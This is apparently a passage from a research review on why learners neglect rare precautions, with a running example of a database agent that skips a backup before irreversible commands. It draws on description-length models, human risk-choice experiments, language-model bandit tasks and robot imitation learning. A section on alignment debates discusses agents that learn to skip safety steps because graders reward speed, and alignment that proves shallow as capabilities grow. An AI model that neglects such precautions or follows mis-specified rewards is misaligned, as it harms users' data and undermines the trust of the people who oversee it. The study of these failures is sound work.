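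To measure a feature's complexity, the researchers trained networks on images in which only that feature was informative. They counted the extra bits the networks needed to encode the labels while still learning the feature, so a feature that takes many examples to learn counts as complex. Networks should switch from a simpler feature to a more complex one when the dataset size reaches the difference in complexity divided by the bits the more complex feature saves per image. This is the same formula as before, with s × p as the average saving per demonstration.

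Across all the settings they tried, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. When color was a more reliable guide, networks kept relying on it up to larger datasets. This is the result closest to the case of a rare precaution, because a more reliable color misleads the network in fewer images. The comparison is inexact because each image showed both a color and a shape, whereas the database agent sees a warning sign in only 1 task out of 200. The networks also shifted gradually from one feature to the other, so a real agent might copy in some dangerous tasks well before the threshold and fail to copy in others after it.

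In another setting, more data made the networks less reliable. The images had watermarks that helped predict the answer, but in a different way in each data source. Networks with moderate amounts of data used the digit's shape. With more data, they learned the many watermark patterns and did worse on images whose watermarks no longer matched the answer. A database agent with enough demonstrations might similarly learn that one company's experts copy only on a certain server, and apply that exception elsewhere.

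Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, present a Bayesian formula in which the penalty for complexity rises slightly as the sample size n grows. The formula comes from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's work on models such as neural networks. A simpler but less accurate solution remains more probable as long as n/ln n is less than the difference in complexity divided by the difference in average error.

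In the database example, the average error differs by 5/200 = 0.025 bits, or 0.0173 in the formula's natural-logarithm units. If the complexity differs by 3 on Watanabe's scale, the threshold is about 1,230 demonstrations. Making the warning sign half as common slightly more than doubles the threshold, to about 2,740. The formula is approximate and assumes a large sample and an ideal Bayesian learner. As evidence that ordinary training can behave similarly, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks approached a simple solution before settling on a more complex and accurate one.

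### Frequency and consequences in the training loss

The threshold B/(s × p) doesn't depend on the 2,000 minutes of repair work, because ordinary imitation training gives every example the same weight. Donoway and colleagues show in another toy model that a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of the inputs saves only about π × Δ bits per input on average.

The rule about making a copy saves an average of 0.025 bits per demonstration. A rule about how the expert formats comments might save 1 bit in half of all tasks, or 0.5 bits per demonstration. If each rule takes 30 bits to state, the learner adopts the formatting rule after about 60 demonstrations and the copy rule after about 1,200. It would adopt them in the same order whether a missing copy wasted 2 minutes or 2 million minutes.

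Developers can change this by multiplying the error on each example by a weight that reflects its consequences. If an irreversible task has weight w, the exception saves as many bits as it takes to state after B/(w × s) occurrences, so a weight of 6 reduces the requirement from six occurrences to one. If the weight is 2,000, to reflect the minutes at stake, one irreversible task contributes 10,000 bits in favor of an exception that takes 30 bits to state.

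Weighting also changes which simple policy looks best. The weighted error of "always copy" is about a tenth that of "never copy", so a learner that avoids exceptions will choose "always copy" and be more cautious than the expert. With ordinary imitation, the same learner would recklessly choose "never copy", because "always copy" disagrees with the expert in 199 tasks out of 200.

Such weights don't help if the sample has no irreversible tasks, and someone has to know which demonstrations are dangerous. With a weight of 2,000, one mislabeled demonstration can outweigh all the correct ones. The learner also acts as if about 91 percent of tasks were irreversible (2,000/2,199), so developers can't use its predictions as estimates of the true risk. A large network may also reproduce every demonstration exactly, perhaps by memorizing one particular delete command. Its training error is then zero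 with any weight, even if it skips the copy before the next delete command.

### Memorizing exceptions

In the rule-plus-exception model, which Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley published in 1994, a person learning to sort objects into categories first looks for a simple rule that works most of the time, then memorizes items that break it. They applied the model to a classic task with nine items, two of which break the best single-feature rule. Participants see the items repeatedly and are told the correct answer each time. Exceptions therefore come up in two of every nine trials, about 44 times as often as irreversible database tasks, which come up once in 200. The model shows how people can learn exceptions without giving up a simple rule, but such tasks provide little evidence about exceptions that rare.

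The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that an accurate learner often has to memorize rare cases. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare but together common. If a learner has seen a kind only once, it can't tell whether that kind will come up again. Memorizing the example avoids a mistake if it does, and does little harm if it doesn't.

Ignoring everything seen only once can cause a large loss. Suppose 5 kinds of situation each appear exactly twice in 200 demonstrations. A companion to the Good–Turing estimate then suggests that the kinds seen exactly once will together make up about 2 × 5/200, or 5 percent, of future tasks. A learner that ignores those kinds could go wrong on all of these tasks.

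Feldman's argument favors memorizing a case after one occurrence, whereas the database learner does so only after six. They differ because Feldman counts only mistakes on future tasks, while description length also includes the storage used. Large networks have plenty of storage and can fit single examples. But memorizing that a copy was made before one command on one table helps with later tasks only if the network treats those tasks as similar to the first.

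A more general exception can cover many rare cases. In the earlier example with 100 kinds of irreversible command, each kind occurs in 1 task out of 20,000. A separate exception for each kind would take 30 bits to encode and would save that many only after about 120,000 demonstrations. The rule "copy before anything irreversible" might take 40 bits, but it applies to all 100 kinds, so it would save that many after eight occurrences, or 1,600 demonstrations. A preference for simplicity helps here, and researchers have measured a preference for general over narrow solutions in fine-tuned language models. But the learner must already have a concept of irreversibility, or the general rule will take far more than 40 bits.

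In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that neural networks learn separate skills one after another, with those the training data require most often coming first. They used the idea to explain why networks improve smoothly as they grow or receive more data, even if each skill appears suddenly. The description-length calculation gives the same order when all skills take equally long to describe and each shortens the description of the data by the same amount every time it is needed. With the numbers used here, a network would learn a skill needed in every tenth demonstration after about 60 demonstrations and the copy after 1,200.

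Other studies partly support this order. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work in which small language models learned patterns in pairs of neighboring words before they learned longer sequences and nested parentheses. The early patterns are both simpler and more common, so the result doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of complexity.

Chance also affects what a model learns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, with different random starting values for each run. Some abilities appeared suddenly and at random points in training. The study didn't test whether models learn more frequent skills first, but its results suggest that two models trained on the same demonstrations could differ in whether they learn a rare precaution before training ends.

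### The debate over data efficiency and alignment

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend. They disagree about whether better data efficiency, which they usually call sample efficiency, would help them.

Some people expect data efficiency to help, because an efficient learner correctly fills larger gaps between examples and so may behave well further outside its training data. They add that a model that already understands what people want needs little more information to start acting on it. This view holds for the learner that knows the precaution and needs 5 bits to adopt it. But a learner can also be efficient because it strongly prefers simple policies, and that learner fills the gap at the warning sign with "never copy". Developers may also need more alignment data as systems take on specialized work, because each specialty can have its own exceptions.

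Others think that efficient learning mainly improves capabilities. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, argues that general reasoning ability reduces errors in almost any training task, while alignment improves only if trainers deliberately and precisely reward it. By the same calculation, this gap can be large. If better reasoning saves 5 bits in every demonstration, a 30-bit improvement saves as many bits as it adds after six demonstrations, compared with 1,200 for the copy.

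The essay's main concern is that trainers unknowingly reward the wrong behavior. If graders prefer fast work and mark an agent down for the minute it spends copying, the saving s can become negative. More data then makes the neglect worse, even for a learner that knows the precaution well. The 5-bit learner is safe only if the feedback favors making the copy.

The essay also argues that capable systems correct flaws in their skills but not in their values. A model with a bad habit in calculating logarithms will notice when its code fails, but no such failure would show it that its values differ from what its trainers wanted. Backups are a mixed case. A lost table is as clear a signal as failed code, so an agent that wants to keep data safe can learn from it, but only after the first loss.

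In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects an AI system's alignment to prove shallow when its capabilities increase sharply. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them desires for food and sex instead of that goal. In description-length terms, hunger was a short rule that usually served the goal, while early humans lacked the concepts to state it. The analogy is weaker for a language model that already has the relevant concepts, such as what a backup is for.

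A third argument is that efficient learners let developers afford better feedback on each example. If a learner needs only 50 demonstrations instead of 200, the developer can spend $240 on each instead of $60 and have several experts check it. Checking alone wouldn't supply the precaution, because most random samples of 50 tasks include no irreversible ones. But if the developer makes six of the 50 tasks irreversible, even the 30-bit exception saves at least as many bits in describing the demonstrations as it adds to the policy. A learner that counts the policy's bits double would need 12 irreversible tasks.

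## Experiments in which people and language models choose from observed outcomes

People are more willing to protect themselves against a rare loss when they read the odds than when they learn them by trying. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. They usually study it with two unmarked buttons on a screen. Participants lose a few points every time they press one button, which is like taking a routine precaution. When they press the other, they usually lose nothing but occasionally lose a lot. They get no demonstration or warning, so they can learn only from outcomes.

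### Reading the odds or sampling them

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, mention backing up a hard drive as a decision that people usually make from experience. They tested 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Each student faced three of six problems, which were choices between two options with payoffs in points worth 2 cents apiece. Half of the students read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The others could press two buttons as often as they liked without winning or losing anything, and then made one choice that counted.

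| Problem | Option with the better average | Alternative | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 2 | 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 3 | Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 4 | Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
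| 5 | 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 6 | 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the other group did, although the difference in Problem 2 could be due to chance. Sampling didn't always make choices worse. In Problem 1, where the rare outcome is winning nothing, students who gave it little weight picked the better option more often.

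Most students sampled very little, with a median of 15 presses per problem, or about seven per button. On average across the problems, 78 percent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability suggests.

Problem 3 is the closest to a precaution, because the student can accept a sure loss of 3 points to avoid a possible loss of 32. Of the 25 students who sampled, 12 saw the large loss less often than expected, which means never for anyone who pressed the risky button ten times or fewer. All 12 took the risk. Of the other 13, 7 (54 percent) accepted the sure loss, compared with 64 percent of the students who read the odds. If all 25 had chosen like those 13, the difference between the groups would have been 10 percentage points instead of 36.

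Most of the neglect in Problem 3 therefore looks like the missing-case effect. However, 13 students is a very small group, and they may have differed from the others in ways other than luck. A cautious person might press the buttons more often, which makes seeing the loss more likely, and might also be more willing to accept the sure loss.

Recent presses also influenced students' choices more than earlier ones. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's presses into two halves and predicted the final choice from the average payoffs in each half. Predictions from the second half were correct for 75 percent of choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half. A rare loss is seldom among the latest few outcomes, so a student who relied on recent outcomes could neglect a loss that had appeared earlier.

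### How much sampling error explains

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the students' unlucky samples explained the result. When they replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen, a model built for choices between options with known odds accounted for the decisions. On this view, people who sample treat rare events much as people who know the odds do, but many of them see no rare events in their samples.

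Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested this by letting people see every possible outcome. Some of the 121 students they recruited in the Boston area drew every ball from two boxes of 100, with pencil and paper to keep count, and then chose a box for one draw with real money. In one version, the risky box held ten balls worth $40 and 90 worth nothing. The other box held 90 balls worth a smaller amount, which the researchers had set for each student so that the two boxes seemed about equally good.

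Across two versions of the task, students who read the odds chose the risky box 56 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for students who had drawn every ball. Unlucky samples can't explain this gap. But the rare event was a prize, not a loss. The researchers had also used written odds to set the smaller amounts, so the boxes may have seemed less equal to students who learned by drawing.

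Barron and Ursino also reanalyzed a 2003 experiment in which people made 400 choices each. They kept only the participants who had met the rare outcome about as often as expected, roughly half of them. In four of six problems, this group's choices did not differ significantly from those of all participants. In the other two, the group chose the better option more often, but still less than half the time.

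The other experiments that Barron and Ursino review give conflicting results about when underweighting occurs. In one, underweighting disappeared when people watched a series of outcomes without deciding what to sample. In another, it was strong only when people made repeated choices and received the payoff each time. A database agent is in the second situation, since the result of every task affects it.

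In 2018, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig published a meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but part of it remained even when sampling error was almost absent. That part was 10 percentage points out of 36 in Problem 3, and 18 in the experiment with the boxes. These figures come from different problems and few people, but they suggest that the missing-case effect causes at least half of the neglect in experiments where people decide how much to sample.

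### Overestimating a danger and taking the risk anyway

The simplicity effect can't explain the rest, because "always press the safe button" is as short a rule as "always press the risky one". The participants also know that the danger exists. In a second experiment by Barron and Ursino, 24 students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for sure and a 15 percent chance of losing 20. After each choice, they saw the results of both buttons. Everyone saw the same sequence of results, with exactly 15 large losses.

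The students took the risk in 74 percent of all rounds and in 80 percent of the last 50. During those last 50, they estimated the chance of a large loss in the next round. Their average estimate was 27 percent, although they had seen the loss in only about 16 percent of rounds. At 27 percent, the risky button would lose 5.4 points per round on average, compared with 3 points for the safe option. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the chance of the loss but chose as if they underestimated it.

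Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in three larger experiments and offered an explanation in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*. Most participants seemed to believe that they could predict a random sequence. About 77 percent gave estimates that changed systematically with the number of rounds since the last loss. Someone who tries to predict each round will take the risk whenever no loss seems due, which is most of the time. Their estimates also vary a lot from round to round, and because the estimates can be further above the true 15 percent than below it, their average is too high.

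On this account, people's choices largely follow their beliefs. For 83 percent of participants, a higher estimate of the danger went with fewer risky choices. Participants also recalled about 15 of the 18 losses they had seen.

Szollosi and colleagues paid some participants for accurate estimates as well as for good choices. These participants' estimates became more accurate, but in the largest experiment they also took the risk more often. This cost them nothing on average, because both buttons had the same average payoff. Still, a safety test that only measures how likely people think an accident is could be misleading about what they will do.

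Even people who know the odds from the start can take more risks after a few harmless rounds. *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* (Erev, 2024) describes an experiment in which people read that they could lose 1 for sure or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They took the risk 49 percent of the time before they saw any results, and 65 percent of the time after five rounds with feedback. A rare but heavy fine may likewise deter people only until they have broken the rule a few times.

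Erev's explanation is that people rely on small samples of their past experiences. If a loss has a probability of 5 percent, most samples of 13 or fewer rounds don't include it. A person who decides from eight randomly remembered rounds would recall no loss 66 percent of the time, close to the observed rate of risk-taking. A learner can therefore recall no losses even after experiencing several.

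In experiments that Erev reviews, people were least sensitive to a rare outcome three rounds after it occurred and most sensitive 11 to 16 rounds after it, so their samples don't consist only of the latest rounds. They may look for earlier situations that resemble the present one. In an example with a 10 percent chance of a loss, a person in round 64 has about 44 similar situations to draw on if the last three rounds went well, but fewer than five if one of them brought a loss. A sample that small often contains no further loss, so the person takes the risk again soon after an accident.

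### When a rare loss makes people more careful

Some findings point the other way. Ludvig, Madan and Spetch reported in 2014 that people remember extreme outcomes more often than equally frequent moderate ones, overestimate their frequency and give them too much weight in decisions. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that giving extreme outcomes extra weight is a sensible use of limited time. Someone who imagined outcomes only as often as they occur would have to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of thinking of a one-in-a-million disaster.

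In their model, the chance of recalling an outcome is proportional to its probability times its distance from the average outcome. For a person who never makes the backup copy, the average loss is 10 minutes. The loss from an ordinary task is 10 minutes from this average, and the loss from an irreversible one is 1,990 minutes from it. Multiplying these distances by their probabilities, 199/200 and 1/200, gives 9.95 in both cases, so the person recalls an irreversible task half the time, although only one task in 200 is irreversible.

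The model then corrects for this by giving extreme memories less weight. If the person recalls one ordinary task and one disaster, the estimated loss is exactly 10 minutes. Two memories can therefore be enough if one is a disaster. The model doesn't help someone whose 50 tasks all went well, unless they have heard about someone else's accident. Ludvig and colleagues' experiments compared equally frequent outcomes, so they don't show that an extreme outcome stays influential when it is very rare.

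A single bad experience can also cause lasting avoidance. In 2001, Denrell and March called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that after sitting on a hot stove lid, a cat will never sit on one again, even a cold one. The cat avoids all stoves, so it never finds out that most of them are harmless.

In the routine version of the database example, this effect would preserve the precaution. An agent that made the copy every time after its first accident would keep doing so unless it also noticed how rarely it needed the copy. About 95 percent of such agents would have their first accident within 598 tasks and then stop neglecting the copy, but each would first spend 2,000 minutes on repairs. The effect can also end a precaution, since an agent might avoid making copies after one crashed a server.

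The hot-stove effect depends on learners not seeing the results of options they avoid. Barron and Ursino's 24 students saw the results of both buttons in every round, so a student who avoided the risky button would still have seen that it was usually harmless. People who see only the results of their own choices may therefore be more careful after a loss than these students were.

### Warning signs that people overlook

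A triggered precaution also requires someone to notice the trigger. Wolfe and colleagues tested this in 2005 with a search task modeled on airport baggage screening, in which people looked for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 image in 100 contained one, they missed 30 percent. The researchers proposed that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything.

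The warning sign in the database example is half as common as that. If a person overlooks 30 percent of the signs, copying only when a sign appears adds an average of 3 minutes per task, because 30 percent of the irreversible tasks still go wrong. Copying every time adds only 1 minute. The more selective rule is better only for someone who misses fewer than about 10 percent of the signs. Someone who misses a sign may still know the rule, so more examples of the rule wouldn't necessarily help.

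### Small language models that followed the last outcome

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave the two-button task to people and to two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each of 100 rounds, the safe button left the score unchanged. The risky button had a 90 percent chance of adding 1 point and a 10 percent chance of subtracting 10, for an average loss of 0.1 points. After each choice, the task showed the results of both buttons.

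In the chat version, the models received earlier rounds as previous messages in the conversation. In the other version, each new prompt listed all past choices and results. The table also includes an ordinary learning task, in which one button never paid less than the other.

| Learner | Chose the better button in the ordinary task | Took the risk of losing 10 | Risk-task choices that matched the last round's better button |
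|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 71% | 67% |
| Gemini, complete list | 96% | 74% | 81% |
| Gemini, chat | 67% | 85% | 94% |
| GPT, complete list | 77% | 90% | 98% |
| GPT, chat | 59% | 82% | 91% |

The models and the people made similar choices overall, but for different reasons. Right after a loss of 10, the models almost always switched to the safe button. One round later, they mostly went back to the risky one. A learner that always picks the button that did better in the last round would take the risk in about 90 percent of rounds. It would choose the safe button only right after a loss, when another loss is no more likely than usual.

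Both the models and people also neglected the rare outcome when it was good, so a general liking for risk doesn't explain the result. In a mirrored task, pressing the risky button usually lost 1 point but had a 10 percent chance of winning 10, which made it slightly better on average. The models chose it in 14 to 49 percent of rounds, and people chose it in 28 percent.

All learners had the same number of rounds, so the table allows a rough check for the efficiency effect. If better learners neglect rare losses more, those that performed better in the ordinary task should have taken the risk more often. Gemini with the complete list performed best in the ordinary task but took the risk least often of the four model setups. Among the other three, risk-taking rose with performance. Four setups of two small models are too few to show a pattern in either direction.

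The models may focus on recent rounds because of how they store the past. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 70B in the 15th round of repeated two-player games. The researchers could most easily read the opponent's first and last moves from the model's internal activity, and had the most trouble with those in the middle. If a model stores losses in the same way, it may be least likely to use one from the middle of its history. However, the study covered an opponent's moves, not rare accidents.

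None of these experiments gave people or models a strong reason to be careful. In Problem 3, the sure loss is the better choice if the probability of the large loss is above 3/32, or 9.4 percent, and the true probability was 10 percent. In the other choices between a safe button and a rare loss, the true probability was also at most 1.1 times the break-even value. In the database example, it is ten times the break-even value. A person who slightly underweights the danger would press the risky button in these experiments but would still make the backup copy. A learner that follows only the last outcome would skip the copy in 99.5 percent of tasks, however large the possible loss.

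### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models did better in a test with occasional penalties. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with 120 people on a version of the Iowa Gambling Task. Players repeatedly draw cards from four decks, two of which pay more at first but are worse in the long run because of their penalties.

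All five language models chose the good decks more often than people did. In a statistical model of the choices, four of them also reacted more strongly to penalties than people did, and GPT-4o reacted about as strongly. Most of the language models learned faster than people, so this is evidence against a general tendency of fast learners to neglect rare precautions. But players can learn to avoid the bad decks only if they encounter enough penalties, and most agents that see 50 database tasks don't encounter any.

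In a second test, players were told the odds, guessed which color of box hid a coin, and decided how much to bet. Three of the five language models took more risk than people, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more cautious. People bet less when the odds were close to even, but DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet around 90 percent at all odds, including those at which they would lose four times in ten. Betting a lot on the likelier color raises average winnings but also makes losses larger. According to another fitted model, all five language models treated improbable outcomes as less probable than they were, and did so more than people. Language models can therefore underweight a rare event without drawing a misleading sample.

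Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles. Each gamble appeared either as payoffs with probabilities or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, while the choices of conversational models depended more on wording and order.

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made similar choices in the two formats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices differed somewhat more. The choices of conversational models differed a lot, as did those of nearly all the open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Training in reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use a history of outcomes well.

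The least likely payoff in this study still had a probability of 10 percent, in a choice between a 10 percent chance of losing 7 and a 20 percent chance of losing 4. No pair offered a small, certain loss as protection against a rare disaster. A random list of 20 payoffs would lack a 10 percent event only 12 percent of the time, but it would lack a 1-in-200 event about 90 percent of the time, and even a list of 100 would usually lack one.

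Even a model that averages correctly gets an average loss of zero from a list without accidents, just like the learners that trusted the observed accident rate. Reasoning may stop a model from relying too much on the last outcome, but it prevents the missing-case effect only if the model also considers dangers that aren't on the list.

### Option names and stored lessons in newer models

A language model usually has some information about its options before it tries them. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested how the names of options affect what models learn from rewards. When the names were made of letters and numbers, the models explored much like a standard algorithm that tries uncertain options and uses only the rewards. Meaningful names could lead the models away from the options that the rewards favored. This effect varied a lot between models and tasks, and it persisted in large reasoning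 models.

Experiments with unmarked buttons may therefore underestimate how careful a model would be with a step called "backup". The name can lead the model to use what it already knows about lost data, which a sample of 50 tasks would not teach it. A name could also make the model less careful if an unsafe option were called something reassuring, such as "safe mode".

Language models can also choose badly when their beliefs are accurate. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an experiment in which eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, gave investment advice. Irrelevant cues changed their recommendations, even though their probability estimates stayed close to the correct ones. Asking a model about a danger therefore doesn't reliably show how it will act, as with the students who overestimated a loss and risked it anyway.

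Agents can also store their experiences as written lessons. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether a lesson written after one unlucky result can mislead 11 current models. Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools. One had succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of its recorded runs and the other in 50 to 70 percent. A model read about a run in which the better tool failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then saw the lesson, the latest result and the success rates from at least 180 earlier runs of each tool, and chose a tool for the next run.

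The models chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases with the lesson and in 0.4 percent when an irrelevant note replaced it, although their input still showed that the better tool had just failed. The last outcome alone therefore had very little influence, unlike in the small models from 2024. However, the new models had a summary of success rates, while the older ones had to work out the averages themselves.

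The result resembles the hot-stove effect, because one failure made the models less likely to choose the better option. Some of this avoidance may have been reasonable. When the record didn't specify whether failures were independent, a recent failure could mean that the tool was broken, and the effect was 18 percentage points. The effect was only 4 points when the record stated that failures were independent. It was below 10 points in all five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but reached 35 points in one of the other six.

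For precautions, the opposite kind of luck matters more, because an agent that skips a backup copy usually loses nothing. Nakayashiki also tested this, using lessons from runs in which the worse tool happened to succeed. These lessons had almost no measurable effect on the next choice (0.2 percentage points). But each session included only one lesson, along with a record showing that the tool was unreliable. An agent that skips the copy in the database example would write many such lessons, and its record would show no failures until the first accident.

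## Experiments with robots and driving systems that imitate few demonstrations

A robot that imitates an expert learns only from the situations that the expert got into. Skilled experts rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to get out of it.

### How small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

In behavior cloning, the simplest method of imitation, a neural network learns to predict the expert's action at each recorded moment. Once the network controls a robot, its outputs affect its next inputs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that even a slightly misaligned grasp can lead to a view that no demonstration contains. The network is more likely to make another mistake there, so errors compound. Suppose a robot has a 1 percent chance per step of leaving the demonstrated path and never returns. In a task of 100 steps, it spends an average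 of 37 steps off the path. If it could always return after one step, the average would be only about 1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the average for the robot that never returns from 37 to 114.

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner does the task itself, and the expert then gives the right action for each situation it reached. Developers add these answers to the data, retrain the learner and repeat. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) applies DAgger to a vehicle whose cloned policy had not learned to recover from errors.

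Early driving studies found that more data doesn't always solve the problem. In 2018, the self-driving company Waymo reported that 30 million examples of expert driving were not enough for plain behavior cloning. It also trained its ChauffeurNet system on artificially disturbed trajectories, including some that ended in a collision or off the road. In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues described a policy that sometimes failed to start again after stopping. Cars standing still in the recordings usually stayed still the next moment, so the policy had learned to link low speed with not accelerating. It was too cautious because it neglected the rare action of driving off.

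Recoveries resemble triggered precautions, because a competent expert needs them only occasionally. In *SAFE-GIL* (2024), the researchers deliberately pushed the expert's robot toward obstacles during the demonstrations, so the recordings showed how to steer away. The resulting policies collided much less often than policies trained by ordinary behavior cloning, especially when there were few demonstrations. Without the pushes, the expert never reached some dangerous states even as the number of demonstrations grew, so more recordings of the same kind don't always remove the missing-case effect. But as the pushes shifted the data toward dangerous states, the policy got worse at the task itself.

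### Ten tasks with unequal numbers of demonstrations

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, tested what happens when a robot has many demonstrations of some tasks and few of others. They fine-tuned MiniVLA, a small model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They trained one version on 38 to 47 demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks, and the other on 5 to 46 of each. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, repeated the comparison with the same model and numbers of demonstrations, but ran 675 trials per task instead of 90.

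The table shows how success changed between the full and the skewed dataset.

| Task | Demonstrations | Success in the original study | Success in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl beside the plate, onto the plate | 46 → 46 | 78.9% → 56.7% | 56.6% → 68.4% |
| Bowl beside the cookie box, onto the plate | 47 → 28 | 78.9% → 60.0% | 78.2% → 49.6% |
| Bowl on the cookie box, onto the plate | 45 → 19 | 63.3% → 45.6% | 72.7% → 62.2% |
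| Ketchup into the basket | 42 → 15 | 67.8% → 56.7% | 50.3% → 55.2% |
| Soup into the basket | 47 → 11 | 68.9% → 14.4% | 66.3% → 46.7% |
| Plate to the front of the stove | 39 → 9 | 28.9% → 25.6% | 58.5% → 40.5% |
| Bowl onto the cabinet | 47 → 8 | 52.2% → 0% | 54.6% → 36.7% |
| Cream cheese into the bowl | 39 → 7 | 41.1% → 2.2% | 48.3% → 10.5% |
| Wine bottle onto the cabinet | 45 → 6 | 30.0% → 4.4% | 56.4% → 38.1% |
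| Wine bottle onto the rack | 38 → 5 | 11.1% → 0% | 26.2% → 0% |

In the original study, the robot succeeded at putting the bowl on the cabinet in 52.2 percent of trials when its training data included 47 demonstrations of that task, and in none when it included 8. But the skewed dataset was also smaller, with 154 demonstrations instead of 435. Even on the task that kept all 46 of its demonstrations, the success rate fell from 78.9 to 56.7 percent, which suggests that demonstrations of other tasks had helped. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a task being rare from the effect of having less data in total.

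The repeat gave a milder result. The success rate on the bowl-and-cabinet task was still 36.7 percent, and success improved on the task whose number of demonstrations was unchanged. Both studies found large losses for the cream cheese and no successes with the wine rack. Success on rare tasks clearly fell, but by very different amounts in two experiments with the same design.

Zhu and colleagues also found that, across the seven rarer tasks, the share of trials in which the robot didn't reach the object rose from 13 to 44 percent. Once it had reached the object, the risk of a later failure rose by a factor of only about 1.6. The team concluded that the model had too few examples to learn where things were in relation to each other. The robot tried the step and did it badly, which differs from neglecting a precaution.

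Showing the robot the scarce demonstrations more often during training hardly helped. Repeating five recordings doesn't show it any new positions of the bottle. In the strongest setting, the chance of drawing the rarest task rose from about 3 to 8 percent, and overall success was 27.1 percent, compared with 26.5 percent without the change. Two milder settings gave 25.1 percent.

The team got better results by creating new examples. They took recordings in which the arm approached an object in a common task and replaced that object with one from a rare task. Adding six such recordings per task, with matching instructions, raised overall success from 26.5 to 36.1 percent. On a real robot arm with six tasks, the method raised success from 39.1 to 54.1 percent.

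Chen and colleagues think that rare tasks also suffer because the robot falls back on its most common movements. To test this, they put one object on each side of a container and gave the robot up to 20 times as many demonstrations for one object as for the other. As the imbalance grew, the robot more often moved toward the common object when the instruction named the rare one. Hiding the relevant parts of the image strengthened this tendency, and swapping which object was common made the robot favor the other side. If a database agent did the same when unsure what it was looking at, it would skip the copy, because that is the most common behavior.

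Their own training method hides the tenth of the image that seems most relevant to the instruction and the movement. It then trains the model to rely on the difference this part makes, giving more weight to rarer tasks. Average success rose from 40.8 to 53.0 percent overall and from 16.2 to 23.5 percent on the three rarest tasks.

These results also allow a rough check for the efficiency effect, because all the methods started from the same 154 demonstrations. When Chen and colleagues tried the added approach movements, average success rose from 40.8 to 44.8 percent, but success on the three rarest tasks fell from 16.2 to 11.3 percent. A method that learned more from the same data did worse on the rarest tasks, as the efficiency effect predicts. However, the decline came entirely from the wine bottle and the cabinet, and the other two tasks improved slightly. The hiding method improved both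 the average and the three rarest tasks, although its designers built it to favor rare tasks.

### Changing the mix but not the total

Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, compared balanced and unbalanced datasets with the same total number of demonstrations. In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each position, while the unbalanced ones had 9 for one position and 27 for each of the others. In another task, the robot had to open a drawer if a lamp was on and move a slider if it was off. The researchers compared 15 demonstrations of each action with a split of 10 and 20.

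The researchers trained ten policies on each dataset and tested each policy 100 times. All five behaviors succeeded significantly less often when they were underrepresented. The datasets were all the same size, so the decline can't be due to less data overall, though each underrepresented behavior did have fewer examples.

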